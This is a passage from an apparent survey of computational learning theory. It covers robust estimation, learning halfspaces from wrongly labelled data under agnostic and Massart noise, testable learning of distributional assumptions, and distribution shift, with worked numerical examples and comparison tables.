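In Steinhardt's own model, efficient algorithms now match exhaustive search up to a constant factor, because the adversary makes the problem much harder for exhaustive search. Exhaustive search no longer succeeds on cliques of about 40 to about 1,000 nodes, and efficient algorithms also need slightly larger cliques than in the purely random problem.

Steinhardt questions whether finding cliques in that range is meaningful, since it depends on assumptions about parts of the network that have nothing to do with the clique. That is a good argument if the rest of the network is unpredictable, as in his example of social communities. But the result depends on the adversary's ability to build decoys, which Blum and Spencer's adversary lacks because it can only delete links. Against that adversary, exhaustive search still finds cliques of logarithmic size and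 the known efficient algorithms still need cliques of size about √n, so the gap is unchanged.

In other problems, demanding robustness creates a gap. In robust sparse mean estimation, efficient algorithms seem to need about k² samples instead of k to estimate a mean with k nonzero coordinates. This gap does not exist with clean data, because averaging the samples and keeping the k largest coordinates is fast and as accurate as possible. *Reducibility and Statistical-Computational Gaps from Secret Leakage* (2020) therefore calls the gap "induced by robustness" and gives evidence that it is unavoidable. According to *Average-Case Lower Bounds for Learning Sparse Mixtures, Robust Estimation and Semirandom Adversaries* (2019), it persists even if an error of about √ε is acceptable. The gaps in robust mean estimation without sparsity also remain.

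For communities that are dense but not fully connected, the answer may again depend on the adversary. Steinhardt conjectured that under his rules the information-theoretic limit rises to the Kesten-Stigum threshold, the point where researchers believe efficient recovery becomes possible in a standard random model of communities. But *Robust Detection of Planted Subgraphs in Semi-Random Models* (2025) describes a strongly supported conjecture that a gap remains when the adversary can delete links.

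Robustness does not imply tractability in general, at least if planted clique is as hard as it seems. The evidence for the gap in sparse estimation comes from reductions from variants of planted clique that have no adversary. An efficient algorithm for cliques much smaller than √n in those variants would undermine that evidence.

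## When can a classifier be learned efficiently from wrongly labelled examples?

Wrong labels can make learning intractable, even for a classifier as simple as a halfspace. A halfspace multiplies each coordinate of the input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs +1 if the total reaches a threshold and −1 otherwise.

If all the labels are correct, linear programming finds a good halfspace in polynomial time. As *Noise in Classification* (Balcan and Haghtalab, 2020) explains, each example gives one condition on the weights. The weighted sum of its coordinates must be at least 1 if the example is labelled +1 and at most −1 if it is labelled −1. (An extra coordinate that always equals 1 handles the threshold.) These conditions are linear, so a standard solver can find weights that satisfy them. With about d/ε examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, any halfspace that fits them all has an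 error of at most ε on new data.

A few wrong labels usually break this method, because no halfspace then satisfies every condition. If wrong labels are extremely rare, the learner can draw fresh batches until one contains no wrong labels. For 400 coordinates and a target error of 1 per cent, a batch needs about 40,000 examples. Redrawing therefore works when roughly one label in 40,000 is wrong, but when 2 per cent are wrong, a batch with no wrong labels would almost never occur.

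The goal in agnostic learning is an error of at most opt + ε for any pattern of wrong labels, where opt is the error of the best halfspace in d dimensions. An algorithm with unlimited time needs only about d/ε² examples, because it can find the halfspace that makes the fewest mistakes on them. But in 2009 Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra proved that even if some halfspace is right on 99 per cent of the examples, finding one that is right on 51 per cent is NP-hard.

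Their result covers only proper learners, which must return a halfspace. An improper learner may return any classifier it can evaluate quickly, which often makes learning easier. But Amit Daniely showed in 2016 that if a standard conjecture about random logical formulas holds, no efficient learner of either kind can guarantee an error noticeably below one half, even when opt is close to zero. Stefan Tiegel later reached a similar conclusion from the presumed hardness of a lattice problem.

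These results allow any distribution of inputs. Efficient learning becomes possible with restrictions on either the inputs or how the labels go wrong.

### Restricting the inputs

In 2008, Adam Kalai and colleagues gave the first agnostic learner for inputs that have a log-concave distribution, such as a normal one, when an adversary may still choose which labels to change. It uses a polynomial instead of the halfspace.

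Under a log-concave distribution, a low-degree polynomial can approximate a halfspace well on average, although it cannot closely match the jump from −1 to +1 at the boundary everywhere. Log-concave distributions put few points far from the center, where the polynomial's error is large. The required degree k depends on the desired accuracy but not on the dimension.

The algorithm, called polynomial regression, treats every product of up to k coordinates as a new coordinate. It then uses linear programming to find the polynomial p that minimizes the average of |p(x) − y|, where y is the label of x. It then chooses a cut-off θ between −1 and 1 and outputs +1 wherever p(x) is above θ.

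If θ were random, this rule would misclassify an example with probability at most |p(x) − y|/2, so with the best θ its error is at most half the average distance between p(x) and y. The best halfspace differs from the labels by 2 on a fraction opt of the examples, so its average distance from them is 2 × opt. A polynomial within ε of that halfspace on average is therefore within 2 × opt + ε of the labels on average, and the fitted polynomial is at least as close. The resulting classifier has an error of at most opt + ε/2, apart from sampling error.

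The drawback is the running time of about d^k. For normal inputs, *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) cites a bound of d^O(1/ε²). This is polynomial in d for any fixed ε, but the exponent is of order 100 at ε = 10 per cent and of order 10,000 at 1 per cent. The output is also not a halfspace. *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (2026) dates the first proper agnostic learner, meaning one that does output a halfspace, to 2021.

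Much faster methods exist if an error of several times opt is acceptable. One multiplies each input by its label and averages the results. If the inputs are normally distributed around zero, the labels are correct, and the boundary passes through zero, this average is perpendicular to the boundary. An adversary can tilt the average by changing the labels of points far out along the boundary. Changing 2 per cent of the labels this way can tilt the learned boundary by about 7 degrees, so the resulting halfspace disagrees with the true one on about 4 per cent of inputs. As opt shrinks, the ratio of this disagreement to the share of wrong labels grows like √log(1/opt).

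Localization, a method developed by Pranjal Awasthi, Maria-Florina Balcan and Philip Long, removes this growing factor. It starts from a rough halfspace and improves it in rounds. If the current boundary is at an angle α to the best one, most of the inputs that the two classify differently lie in a band around the current boundary with width proportional to α. The algorithm therefore fits a new halfspace to the examples in the band, allowing only small changes of direction. Even a moderately accurate fit there halves the angle, so the next round can use a band half as wide.

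The rounds must stop before the wrong labels dominate the band. If 2 per cent of all labels are wrong, the wrong ones make up at most 4 per cent of a band that holds half the data, but they could make up half of a band that holds 4 per cent. Localization therefore reaches an error of a constant multiple of opt, plus ε, in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. An extended version also withstands false inputs. Before each fit, it reduces the weight of points that add too much variance inside the band, much as the filter does when estimating a mean.

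### Boundaries far from the centre

The localization guarantee applies to boundaries through the centre of the data. Other boundaries may cut off a very small class, and a halfspace can then have low overall error while misclassifying most of that class. For log-concave inputs and arbitrary boundaries, the previous polynomial-time error bound grew roughly like √opt, which is 14 per cent when opt is 2 per cent.

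*Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* (Zheng, 2026), a preprint from November, improves this to C × opt + ε for some constant C. The algorithm returns a single halfspace and doesn't need to know the mean or covariance of the inputs. The input distribution must have a density, but the labels can be wrong in any pattern.

Suppose the smaller class contains 1 per cent of the inputs and 0.01 per cent of the labels are wrong. The algorithm first estimates the mean and covariance of that class, using the robust moment estimator of Kothari and Steurer. It uses these estimates to find a region where the smaller class is no longer rare, which may hold perhaps 10 per cent of all inputs. Up to 0.1 per cent of the labels in this region may be wrong, ten times the overall rate, but a disagreement on 0.1 per cent of the region affects only 0.01 per cent of all inputs.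 Zheng's main geometric result is that a halfspace which nearly agrees with the true one inside the region cannot disagree with it much more outside. If wrong labels are about as common as the smaller class itself, the algorithm does not need such a region, because always predicting the larger class is already accurate enough.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's title may suggest. "Agnostic" usually means an error of opt + ε, which this result does not achieve. It also gives no value for C, and if C were 25, the guarantee at opt = 2 per cent would be no better than a coin toss. The running time is measured in operations on exact real numbers, with no bound on how many digits they need. The proof also relies on another 2026 preprint, by Brayden Letwin, so both need checking.

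### Restricting the noise

The other approach allows any distribution of inputs but limits the adversary. Under random classification noise, each label is wrong independently with the same probability η, below one half. In the 1990s, Avrim Blum and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm for this case with error at most opt + ε, where opt equals η.

Real errors are rarely so uniform. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Moitra (2021) points to surveys in which the amount of noise varies between demographic groups. In an experiment with income data for about 48,800 people, his team added noise to records outside one target group. Many standard methods, including logistic regression, amplified the bias in the data.

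Under Massart noise, the label of input x is wrong with some probability η(x), which can differ between inputs but never exceeds a cap η below one half. The learner knows η but not the individual probabilities. Equivalently, an adversary decides the labels of a randomly selected fraction η of the examples. In agnostic learning, the adversary also chooses which examples to relabel.

Suppose a tenth of the inputs have labels that are wrong with probability 0.2, and all other labels are correct. The best halfspace then errs on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 per cent of examples. But the cap η on the probability of a wrong label is 0.2, and without assumptions about the inputs, the known efficient algorithms guarantee only an error of at most η + ε, or about 20 per cent when ε is small.

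If the 200 wrong labels were instead spread at random over all the inputs, η would be 2 per cent and an efficient algorithm could reach an error of about 2 per cent. Under the conjectures mentioned earlier, no efficient algorithm could guarantee an error much below 50 per cent if an adversary chose the 200 examples.

### The 2019 algorithm

Researchers had asked since 1988 whether an efficient algorithm could learn halfspaces under Massart noise, where each label is flipped with probability at most η. Even when η was 1 per cent, nobody knew how to efficiently guarantee an error of 49 per cent. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gave the first efficient algorithm with an error of η + ε, where ε can be made arbitrarily small.

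The method uses a loss function that is easy to minimise because it is convex. An example on the wrong side of the boundary adds (1 − λ) times its distance from the boundary to the loss, and one on the right side subtracts λ times its distance, with λ set close to η. If the classifier's answer at x differs from the label with probability err(x), the expected loss at x is (err(x) − λ) × distance.

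For random classification noise, minimising this loss once is enough, at least if no points lie very close to the true boundary. With λ = η, correctly classified inputs have err(x) = η and zero loss on average, while misclassified inputs have err(x) = 1 − η and a positive average loss. No halfspace therefore has a lower average loss than the true one.

This argument fails under Massart noise. In the example, with λ = 0.2, a correctly classified input from the noise-free group subtracts 0.2 times its distance from the total loss, and a misclassified one adds 0.8 times its distance. One correct input at distance 8 therefore offsets two mistakes at distance 1. Moving the boundary far from some correctly classified points can lower the total loss even if many points near the boundary are then misclassified.

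The halfspace that minimizes the total cost is still reliable far from its boundary. If λ is slightly above η, the true halfspace has err(x) below λ everywhere, so its total cost is negative, and the minimum must be negative too. For any halfspace, the total cost is the sum, over all distances T, of the average of err(x) − λ over the whole dataset, with examples closer than T to the boundary counted as zero. Since the minimizer's total is negative, this average must be negative for some T, so the examples at least T from its boundary have an average error below λ.

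The algorithm uses this fact repeatedly:

1. Find a halfspace that minimises the cost on the current examples.
2. Find a distance T beyond which its error is at most η + ε.
3. Use this halfspace for all inputs beyond T, and set them aside.
4. Repeat with the remaining examples.

Each round handles a noticeable share of the inputs, so the number of rounds is polynomial. When many points lie very close to the true boundary, the algorithm first transforms the data so that enough of them are some distance from any candidate boundary. The final classifier is a list of halfspaces, each with its own region. Moitra and colleagues later found a proper version with the same error guarantee. They treat learning as a game in which one player proposes a halfspace and the other looks for a slab parallel to its boundary where the halfspace performs worst.

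### Why 20 per cent is hard to beat

In 2020, Balcan and Haghtalab still listed as open the question of whether an efficient algorithm could reach opt + ε under Massart noise whatever the distribution of inputs. The 2019 paper had shown only that replacing its cost function with another convex one would not help. Later lower bounds have largely settled the question.

*Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2020) proved that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can guarantee an error below some constant fraction of η, even when opt is far smaller. *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Nasser and Tiegel, 2022) raised this bound to η. The higher bound also holds when every label is either noise-free or wrong with probability exactly η, as in the example. The 2019 algorithm needs only statistical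 queries, so its guarantee is the best possible for an efficient algorithm in that model.

For η = 0.2, the hard dataset has 80 per cent positive labels, so always answering +1 gives an error of 20 per cent. The inputs look normally distributed except in one hidden direction. Near the centre, positive and negative examples occupy separate narrow stripes along that direction, and every label is correct. Farther out, the two groups have the same distribution, so an input is negative with probability 0.2 regardless of its position. These outer points can be made arbitrarily rare. A classifier that used the hidden direction could therefore have an error of 2 per cent or much less, but both groups match the low moments of a normal distribution so closely that averages don't reveal the stripes.

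A polynomial can separate many stripes that a single flat boundary cannot. Nasser and Tiegel therefore add all products of coordinates up to some degree as new coordinates, which turns the polynomial into a halfspace. Polynomial regression learns by adding the same coordinates. The expanded inputs lie on a thin curved surface in a space of much higher dimension, so their distribution is very far from normal or log-concave.

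Statistical-query bounds do not cover all algorithms. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) gives a bound for all polynomial-time learners, including improper ones, under a cryptographic assumption. The assumption is that it takes nearly exponential time to solve the Learning with Errors problem, which is to tell whether a list of equations in modular arithmetic has a hidden approximate solution or is random. If this holds, no efficient learner can guarantee an error below some constant fraction of η. The theorem does not specify the fraction, so it leaves open whether an algorithm outside the statistical-query model could reach an error such as 10 per cent in the example.

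These bounds concern guarantees that must hold for every distribution of inputs. The 2019 algorithm may do much better than 20 per cent on a particular dataset, but its theorem does not guarantee this.

Collecting more labels can also help if the labellers make independent mistakes. If nine labellers are each wrong with probability 0.2 on the difficult tenth of the inputs, their majority vote is wrong on about 2 per cent of that tenth, or 0.2 per cent of all inputs. Balcan and Haghtalab cite a result that, with a suitable scheme for asking labellers, learning needs only a constant factor more labels than it would if every label were correct.

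### Restricting both

When the inputs are log-concave and the noise is Massart, efficient algorithms can reach an error of opt + ε, or about 2 per cent in the example. Localization works better here because the adversary cannot concentrate wrong labels near the boundary. At most about 20 per cent of the labels in the band are wrong, however narrow it is, so the rounds can continue.

The first analysis of this approach required a cap of roughly one in a million. A later version runs polynomial regression inside each band, replaces the given labels with the polynomial's much more accurate predictions, and then fits a halfspace to those. It works for any fixed cap below one half, but the exponent in its running time grows as the cap approaches one half.

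This version assumes that the boundary passes through the centre. For arbitrary boundaries, some hardness remains even when the inputs are exactly normally distributed. *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm whose running time is d^O(log(1/γ)) times a polynomial in 1/ε, where γ is the larger of ε and the share of inputs on the smaller side of the boundary. When γ is as small as ε, a lower bound of d^Ω(log(1/ε)) shows that statistical-query algorithms cannot do much better. At d = 400 and ε = 1 per cent, d^log(1/ε) is about 10^12, ignoring constants in the exponent.

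Massart noise is a special case of arbitrary wrong labels, so the lower bound also applies to agnostic learning. Therefore, no polynomial-time statistical-query algorithm can reduce the constant C in Zheng's guarantee to 1, even for normally distributed inputs.

A margin assumption is another way to restrict the inputs. After the data are rescaled to have length at most 1, every input must lie at least γ from the true boundary, where γ now stands for the margin. The distribution can otherwise be anything. The 2019 algorithm is simpler under this assumption, and its running time is also polynomial in 1/γ, but it still guarantees only an error of about η. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) gives an efficient algorithm that needs close to the smallest possible number of examples.

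In the table, "polynomial" means polynomial in both d and 1/ε.

| Assumption about inputs | Assumption about wrong labels | Achievable error | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wrong labels | ε | Polynomial |
| None | Random, with rate η | opt + ε, where opt = η | Polynomial |
| None | Massart, with cap η | η + ε | Polynomial |
| None | None | Not noticeably below 1/2, under standard conjectures | Polynomial |
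| Margin γ | Massart, with cap η | η + ε | Polynomial, also in 1/γ |
| Log-concave | None | opt + ε | d^k, where k depends on ε |
| Log-concave | None | C × opt + ε | Polynomial |
| Log-concave, boundary through the centre | Massart, with fixed cap below 1/2 | opt + ε | Polynomial |
| Normal, any boundary | Massart, with fixed cap below 1/2 | opt + ε | d^O(log(1/ε)) |

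## Can an algorithm check the assumptions it relies on?

The theorems for the efficient agnostic learners of halfspaces assume that the inputs have a normal or log-concave distribution. Like the filter, these learners return an answer whether or not their assumption holds, so a user who cannot check the assumption doesn't know whether the theorem applies.

Checking for normality directly is impossible, even in one dimension. *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari, 2022) gives a short proof. Suppose someone makes a list of 100 million draws from a normal distribution, then generates data by picking entries from the list at random. A sample of 1,000 picks has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of containing a repeat, and without one it looks exactly like 1,000 normal draws. Yet the distribution of the picks is at total variation distance 1 from the normal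 distribution, the largest distance possible, because the list contains only finitely many values. The same argument works for any sample size if the list is long enough. For data made up of d yes-or-no answers, a test for the uniform distribution exists, but it needs about 2^(d/2) samples, or about 10^15 when d is 100.

Measuring the classifier's error on fresh examples doesn't solve the problem either. If all labels are correct, a low error rate proves success because the best halfspace makes no errors. But suppose some labels are wrong and the classifier errs on 25 per cent of fresh examples. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, point out that this error rate fits two explanations. The inputs may be normally distributed and every halfspace may err on at least 24 per cent of examples, or the learner may have missed an almost perfect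 halfspace because the inputs are not normally distributed.

### Accept or reject

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's solution is to test only what the learner needs. In their model, called testable learning, an algorithm receives labelled examples and either rejects them or accepts them and returns a classifier. It must meet two conditions:

- **Soundness:** whatever the distribution of the examples, the algorithm is unlikely to accept and return a classifier with an error above opt + ε.
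- **Completeness:** if the inputs have the assumed distribution, the algorithm accepts with high probability.

An algorithm that rejected everything would be sound, but completeness rules it out. The definition allows the algorithm to accept data that are not normal, such as numbers drawn from the list of 100 million, as long as its classifier is close to the best.

Soundness still requires the examples to be independent draws from one distribution, and the error bound covers only new data from that distribution. An accepted classifier can also have a high error rate. If the best halfspace errs on 24 per cent of examples, a classifier that errs on 25 per cent satisfies the guarantee for ε = 1 per cent.

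### Comparing moments

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's algorithm for halfspaces assumes normal inputs with variance 1 in every direction and no correlation between coordinates. It works as follows:

1. Reject if too many examples have a very large coordinate. Otherwise discard those examples.
2. For every product of up to k coordinates, compute the average over the remaining examples.
3. Reject if any average differs from its value for the normal distribution by more than a small tolerance.
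4. Otherwise accept, and learn a classifier by polynomial regression.

For the normal distribution, x₁² averages 1, x₁x₂ averages 0 and x₁⁴ averages 3. In the earlier example, half the population comes from a normal distribution with variance 0.5 and half from one with variance 1.5. The population's overall variance is 1 in every direction, so it passes all the comparisons for products of two coordinates. But x₁⁴ averages 3.75 instead of 3, so the algorithm rejects the population if k is at least 4.

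Polynomial regression works if some low-degree polynomial is close to the best halfspace on average, even when the data are not normal. Such a polynomial is inaccurate near the halfspace's boundary and far from the centre. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that if enough of the data's moments match those of a normal distribution, few points lie in either region, whatever the direction of the boundary. Matching moments are therefore enough for the regression to work, though they do not prove that the data are normal.

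Gollakota and colleagues found a more general explanation. Suppose a halfspace f lies between two polynomials of degree k, so that p ≤ f ≤ q at every point, and the average of q − p is at most ε for normal inputs. The average of a degree-k polynomial depends only on moments up to order k. If the data's moments match those of the normal distribution up to that order, the average of q − p on the data is also at most about ε. Since f lies between p and q, the polynomial q is then within about ε of f on average. This argument fails for an ordinary approximation, because |q − f| is not a polynomial and matching moments do not determine its average.

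For example, a simpler rule might output 1 for points at least 3 from the centre along some direction v, and 0 for all others. Its output always lies between 0 and ⟨x, v⟩⁴/81. If the data's fourth moments match those of a standard normal distribution, ⟨x, v⟩⁴ averages 3, so at most 3/81, or 3.7 per cent, of the data can lie that far out. The true share for that distribution is 0.27 per cent. Higher-degree polynomials give tighter bounds.

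Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's algorithm runs in time d^O(1/ε⁴), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Gollakota and colleagues reduced this to d^O(1/ε²), which matches ordinary polynomial regression, so in theory the check adds almost no running time. In practice, nobody could run Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's version, because at ε = 10 per cent its formula requires moments up to about order 280,000. Even if it stopped at order 4, the tolerance for data with 400 coordinates would be about 2 × 10^−11, and normally distributed data could be expected to meet it only with more than 10^21 samples.

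### When checking costs more than learning

For some classifiers, a reliable check takes far longer than learning. One example is the class of convex sets, where the classifier outputs +1 inside a convex region and −1 outside. For normally distributed inputs and a fixed ε, an ordinary agnostic learner takes time d^O(√d), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that any algorithm that also checks its assumption needs time 2^Ω(d). They found a similar gap for monotone functions of yes-or-no features, in which changing a feature from no to yes never changes the output from +1 to −1. Learning these functions takes about 2^√d steps without the check and about 2^d with it. For 400 features, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about a million steps compared with 10^120.

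The proof for convex sets again uses a long list of points drawn from a normal distribution. In high dimensions, nearly all the listed points lie outside the region spanned by the others. For any choice of those points, some convex set therefore contains the chosen ones and leaves out the rest. If the choice is random, the algorithm cannot predict the label of a point it hasn't seen, even though a perfect classifier exists. It cannot safely reject either, because the data look like normally distributed inputs with random labels, which completeness requires it to accept. To succeed, it would have to see a large part of the list, which is exponentially long.

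Gollakota and colleagues showed that this pattern is general. The amount of data that testable learning needs depends on the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well its best classifier can fit random labels. The sample must be large enough that no classifier in the class fits such labels much better than chance. Ordinary learning for a known distribution can sometimes succeed with less data. Simple classes meet this requirement more easily, and the best-understood testers are for halfspaces, combinations of a few halfspaces, small decision trees and shallow logical circuits.

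### One test for many distributions

A tester that compares the data's moments with those of one distribution may reject usable data. For example, if each coordinate is uniform with variance 1, x₁⁴ averages 1.8 instead of 3, so the tester for normal data rejects. Yet this distribution is log-concave, and localization would learn a halfspace from it in polynomial time. The user could test for uniform data instead, but would have to know in advance which distribution to expect.

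*An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces* (2023) gave the first tester-learners for halfspaces that run in time polynomial in both d and 1/ε. Their error is at most a constant multiple of opt, plus ε, when the wrong labels are arbitrary, but they still compare the data with a single target distribution. In *Tester-Learners for Halfspaces*, Gollakota, Klivans and colleagues (2023) removed that restriction for boundaries through the centre. Their algorithm has the same kind of error bound but accepts every distribution that satisfies a Poincaré inequality and a few milder conditions. These include all strongly log-concave distributions, which are normal distributions and others whose density falls off at least as fast in a certain sense.

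The learner needs the points near its boundary to be spread out along the boundary. If they were bunched together, a halfspace at a large angle to the best one could look almost as good during training. A bound on the fourth moment rules this out. Suppose that, along a given direction, the average fourth power of the points' positions is at most three times the square of their average squared position. Then at least a twelfth of the points have a squared position above half the average. To check this bound in every direction at once, the algorithm searches for a sum-of-squares certificate, which exists whenever the Poincaré inequality holds. The algorithm does not need to know the exact moments of the data.

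*Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) sketches a similar approach for subgaussian data. It combines polynomial regression with the certificates that the 2024 theorem on subgaussian distributions guarantees.

### Testing the noise

The fast learners for Massart noise lose their guarantee if the noise is not Massart, so assumptions about wrong labels also need checking. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient algorithm that tests such an assumption, for halfspaces with a boundary through the centre. The algorithm must accept if the inputs are normally distributed and the noise is Massart with a fixed cap below one half. Whenever it accepts, it outputs a halfspace with an error of at most opt + ε, even if the noise is not Massart. If it rejects, the user can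 use the slower tester for arbitrary wrong labels.

The algorithm takes a candidate halfspace from any learner for Massart noise and tries to certify that no other halfspace has a much lower error rate. Two halfspaces can differ in error rate only because of the inputs they classify differently. If their boundaries meet at an angle of 3.6 degrees, they disagree on 2 per cent of normally distributed inputs. Suppose the noise cap is 0.2 and the candidate is the true halfspace. The candidate is then wrong on at most a fifth of those inputs, or 0.4 per cent of the total, and the other halfspace is wrong on the rest, which is at least 1.6 per cent of the total.

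A certificate must cover every rival, and checking them one at a time would take 2^Ω(d) time. Goel and colleagues instead divide the space into thin strips parallel to the candidate's boundary and compare low-degree moments within each strip. This shows how often the candidate disagrees with any rival. They also need to limit the candidate's mistakes in the region of disagreement, but the adversary influences where those mistakes occur, so the moments of those mistakes need not match any fixed values. They therefore use a second test that rejects only if certain averages are too large, so removing points never causes a rejection.

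The method fails if the cap is one half. Suppose every label is a fair coin toss. Every classifier then has an error of 50 per cent, so any answer is optimal and learning is trivial. A testable learner must accept these data, and by accepting it certifies that no halfspace does noticeably better than its own answer. But there are other datasets on which some halfspace does noticeably better, and under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm can distinguish their labels from coin tosses. An efficient testable learner would distinguish them, either by rejecting the data or by finding a classifier with an error below 50 per cent. Goel and colleagues conclude that testable learning takes more than polynomial time in this case.

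In 2026, Diakonikolas and colleagues extended noise testing to boundaries that need not pass through the centre. These are harder because one class may be rare. If a class contains 1 per cent of the inputs, a polynomial with an average error of 1 per cent may miss the class entirely. For a class containing a fraction γ of the inputs, earlier sandwiching polynomials would need a degree of order 1/γ² to be accurate enough, which is about 10,000 in this example. The new polynomials have an error proportional to the size of the class, and their degree grows only with a fixed power of the boundary's distance from the centre, which is about 2.3 for a 1 per cent class.

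The running time also depends on the cap η. Even for boundaries close to the centre, the exponent of d is about 1/(1 − 2η)², or about 3 for η = 0.2 and 100 for η = 0.45. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that statistical-query algorithms cannot avoid this growth if they must test their assumptions, although they can avoid it if they only have to learn.

The table compares running times for normal inputs. It omits logarithmic factors in the exponents, and "polylog" means a fixed power of the logarithm.

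| Classifier and wrong labels | Error | Learning only | Learning with a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspace, arbitrary wrong labels | opt + ε | d^O(1/ε²) | d^O(1/ε²) |
| Halfspace through the centre, arbitrary wrong labels | C × opt + ε | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Halfspace through the centre, Massart with fixed cap below 1/2 | opt + ε | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Any halfspace, Massart with fixed cap below 1/2 | opt + ε | d^O(log(1/ε)) | d^polylog(1/ε) |
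| Halfspace, every label a coin toss | opt + ε | Trivial | d^Ω(1/ε²) for statistical-query algorithms |
| Convex set, arbitrary wrong labels, fixed ε | opt + ε | d^O(√d) | At least 2^Ω(d) |

### Data from a new source

A classifier that passes all these tests may still fail at a hospital with different patients. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, consider a learner that has labelled examples from the first hospital and only unlabelled ones from the second. The learner must accept if both hospitals' inputs have the same distribution, and whenever it accepts, its classifier must have low error at the second hospital. Earlier theory bounded this error using a measure of distance between the two distributions, but every known way to compute that distance takes exponential time, even for halfspaces.

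One of their methods compares the moments of the new inputs with those of the training distribution. Another checks only the inputs whose labels are uncertain. If the training labels are correct, the learner can find the true boundary to within a small angle, so only inputs close to the boundary are uncertain. The learner counts the new inputs in this region and accepts the full set if there are few. A large shift that keeps patients away from the boundary does no harm, and the test allows it.

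This works only if the learner knows the boundary very precisely. In 400 dimensions, a typical input is about 20 from the centre, so a slight rotation moves the boundary a long way. An uncertainty of 1 degree leaves about 27 per cent of normally distributed inputs in doubt, while 0.1 degree leaves about 3 per cent. The learner cannot locate the boundary this precisely if it is so far from the centre that nearly all training examples have the same label. In that case, Klivans and colleagues use moments to certify that the rare class is also rare in the new data, much as in the 3.7 per cent bound above, and predict the common label for every input. The combined method takes time d^O(log(1/ε)) when the training inputs are normally distributed and the labels are correct.

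Unlabelled data cannot reveal a change in what the labels mean. Suppose the second hospital has identical scans but uses a stricter definition of a tumour. The inputs will pass every comparison, but the classifier will still make errors under the new definition. The guarantee therefore includes a term λ, the smallest total error that any single halfspace can achieve on the two hospitals' labelled data. Klivans and colleagues prove that an error of order λ is unavoidable. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends this approach from simple classifiers to neural networks and to predicting numbers, and its error bound includes a similar term.

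### Testing for differences that matter

The successful testers all look for a limited set of differences between distributions. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) generalizes this by defining a distance relative to a fixed class of yes-or-no rules. The fooling distance between two distributions is the largest difference, over all rules in the class, between how often a rule answers yes on one distribution and how often it does on the other. If the class contains every possible rule, this is total variation distance.

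In their example, a researcher has the yes-or-no medical features of patients with some disease and knows that every combination of features is equally common in the general population. The researcher wants to know if a small decision tree can pick out a group that is over-represented among the patients. Answering this takes far fewer samples than testing for every possible departure from uniformity. If the rules that define the group are halfspaces instead, about d/ε² samples are enough, where d is the number of features. For 400 features and ε = 10 per cent, that is 40,000 samples, compared with about 10^60 for a full test. Finding the rule with the largest difference may still take a long time.

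Bun and colleagues argue that this is the kind of testing that testable learning depends on. They show that any efficient testable learner yields an efficient test of fooling distance. For halfspaces, the test can mix the data with samples from the reference distribution, label each point by its source, and run the learner on the result. If the two distributions are the same, no halfspace can predict the source better than chance. If some halfspace distinguishes them, the learner must either reject or find a classifier that does better than chance. Conversely, a test of fooling distance yields a testable learner if the learner may also request labels for points it chooses. With such queries, Bun and colleagues obtain testable learners that return an actual halfspace or decision tree, which earlier learners without queries could not do.

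*Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to property testing, which asks whether an unknown function has some property or is far from every function that does. In this version, called distribution-robust testing, the algorithm may answer yes, answer no or abstain. It may abstain only if the inputs do not have the assumed distribution, and a yes or no answer must be correct whatever the distribution.

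Most of their algorithms run a simpler test twice, once on the real inputs and once on ideal inputs that the algorithm generates itself. The first run rejects if the function is far from having the property on the real inputs, and the second accepts if the function has the property. If the two runs agree, their answer is reliable. Otherwise, the algorithm abstains.

Checking an assumption can take about as few queries as relying on it. A tester that checks its assumption about the inputs needs only about 1/ε queries to test whether a function is a conjunction, which answers yes only if certain features all have specified values. This number does not depend on d, the number of features, whereas without any assumption about the inputs it must grow like d^(1/3). Monotone functions are much harder to test. About √d queries are enough if the inputs are known to be uniform, but a distribution-robust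 tester that chooses all its queries in advance needs at least 2^Ω(d^(1/4)). The option to abstain does not help much here, because recognising when to abstain also takes many queries.

The same group's companion paper, *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026), studies how to check whether a function is a halfspace, which would tell a user whether a linear classifier is worth training. If the tester can query the function, a distribution-robust one needs about d^(2/3) queries, where d is the number of coordinates, compared with about d for one that makes no assumption. If it has only random labelled samples, about √d are enough for normal inputs with variance 1 in every direction, but a distribution-robust tester needs at least d^(2/3). For a million coordinates, ignoring constants, that is at least 10,000 samples instead of 1,000. This lower bound holds even when the inputs are known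 to be normal with variance between 1 and 1.01 in every direction. A tester that uses about √d samples therefore fails for some distributions in that range, even if it is provably correct when every variance is exactly 1.

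## When can a classifier that withstands altered inputs be learned efficiently?

Evasion attacks alter the inputs of a trained classifier. To state a guarantee against them, theorists give each input a perturbation set, which contains every version of the input that the attacker may submit in its place. For a photograph, the set might contain all images in which no pixel's brightness differs from the original by more than 1 per cent. A classifier's robust error is the probability that it misclassifies at least one version in a new input's perturbation set.

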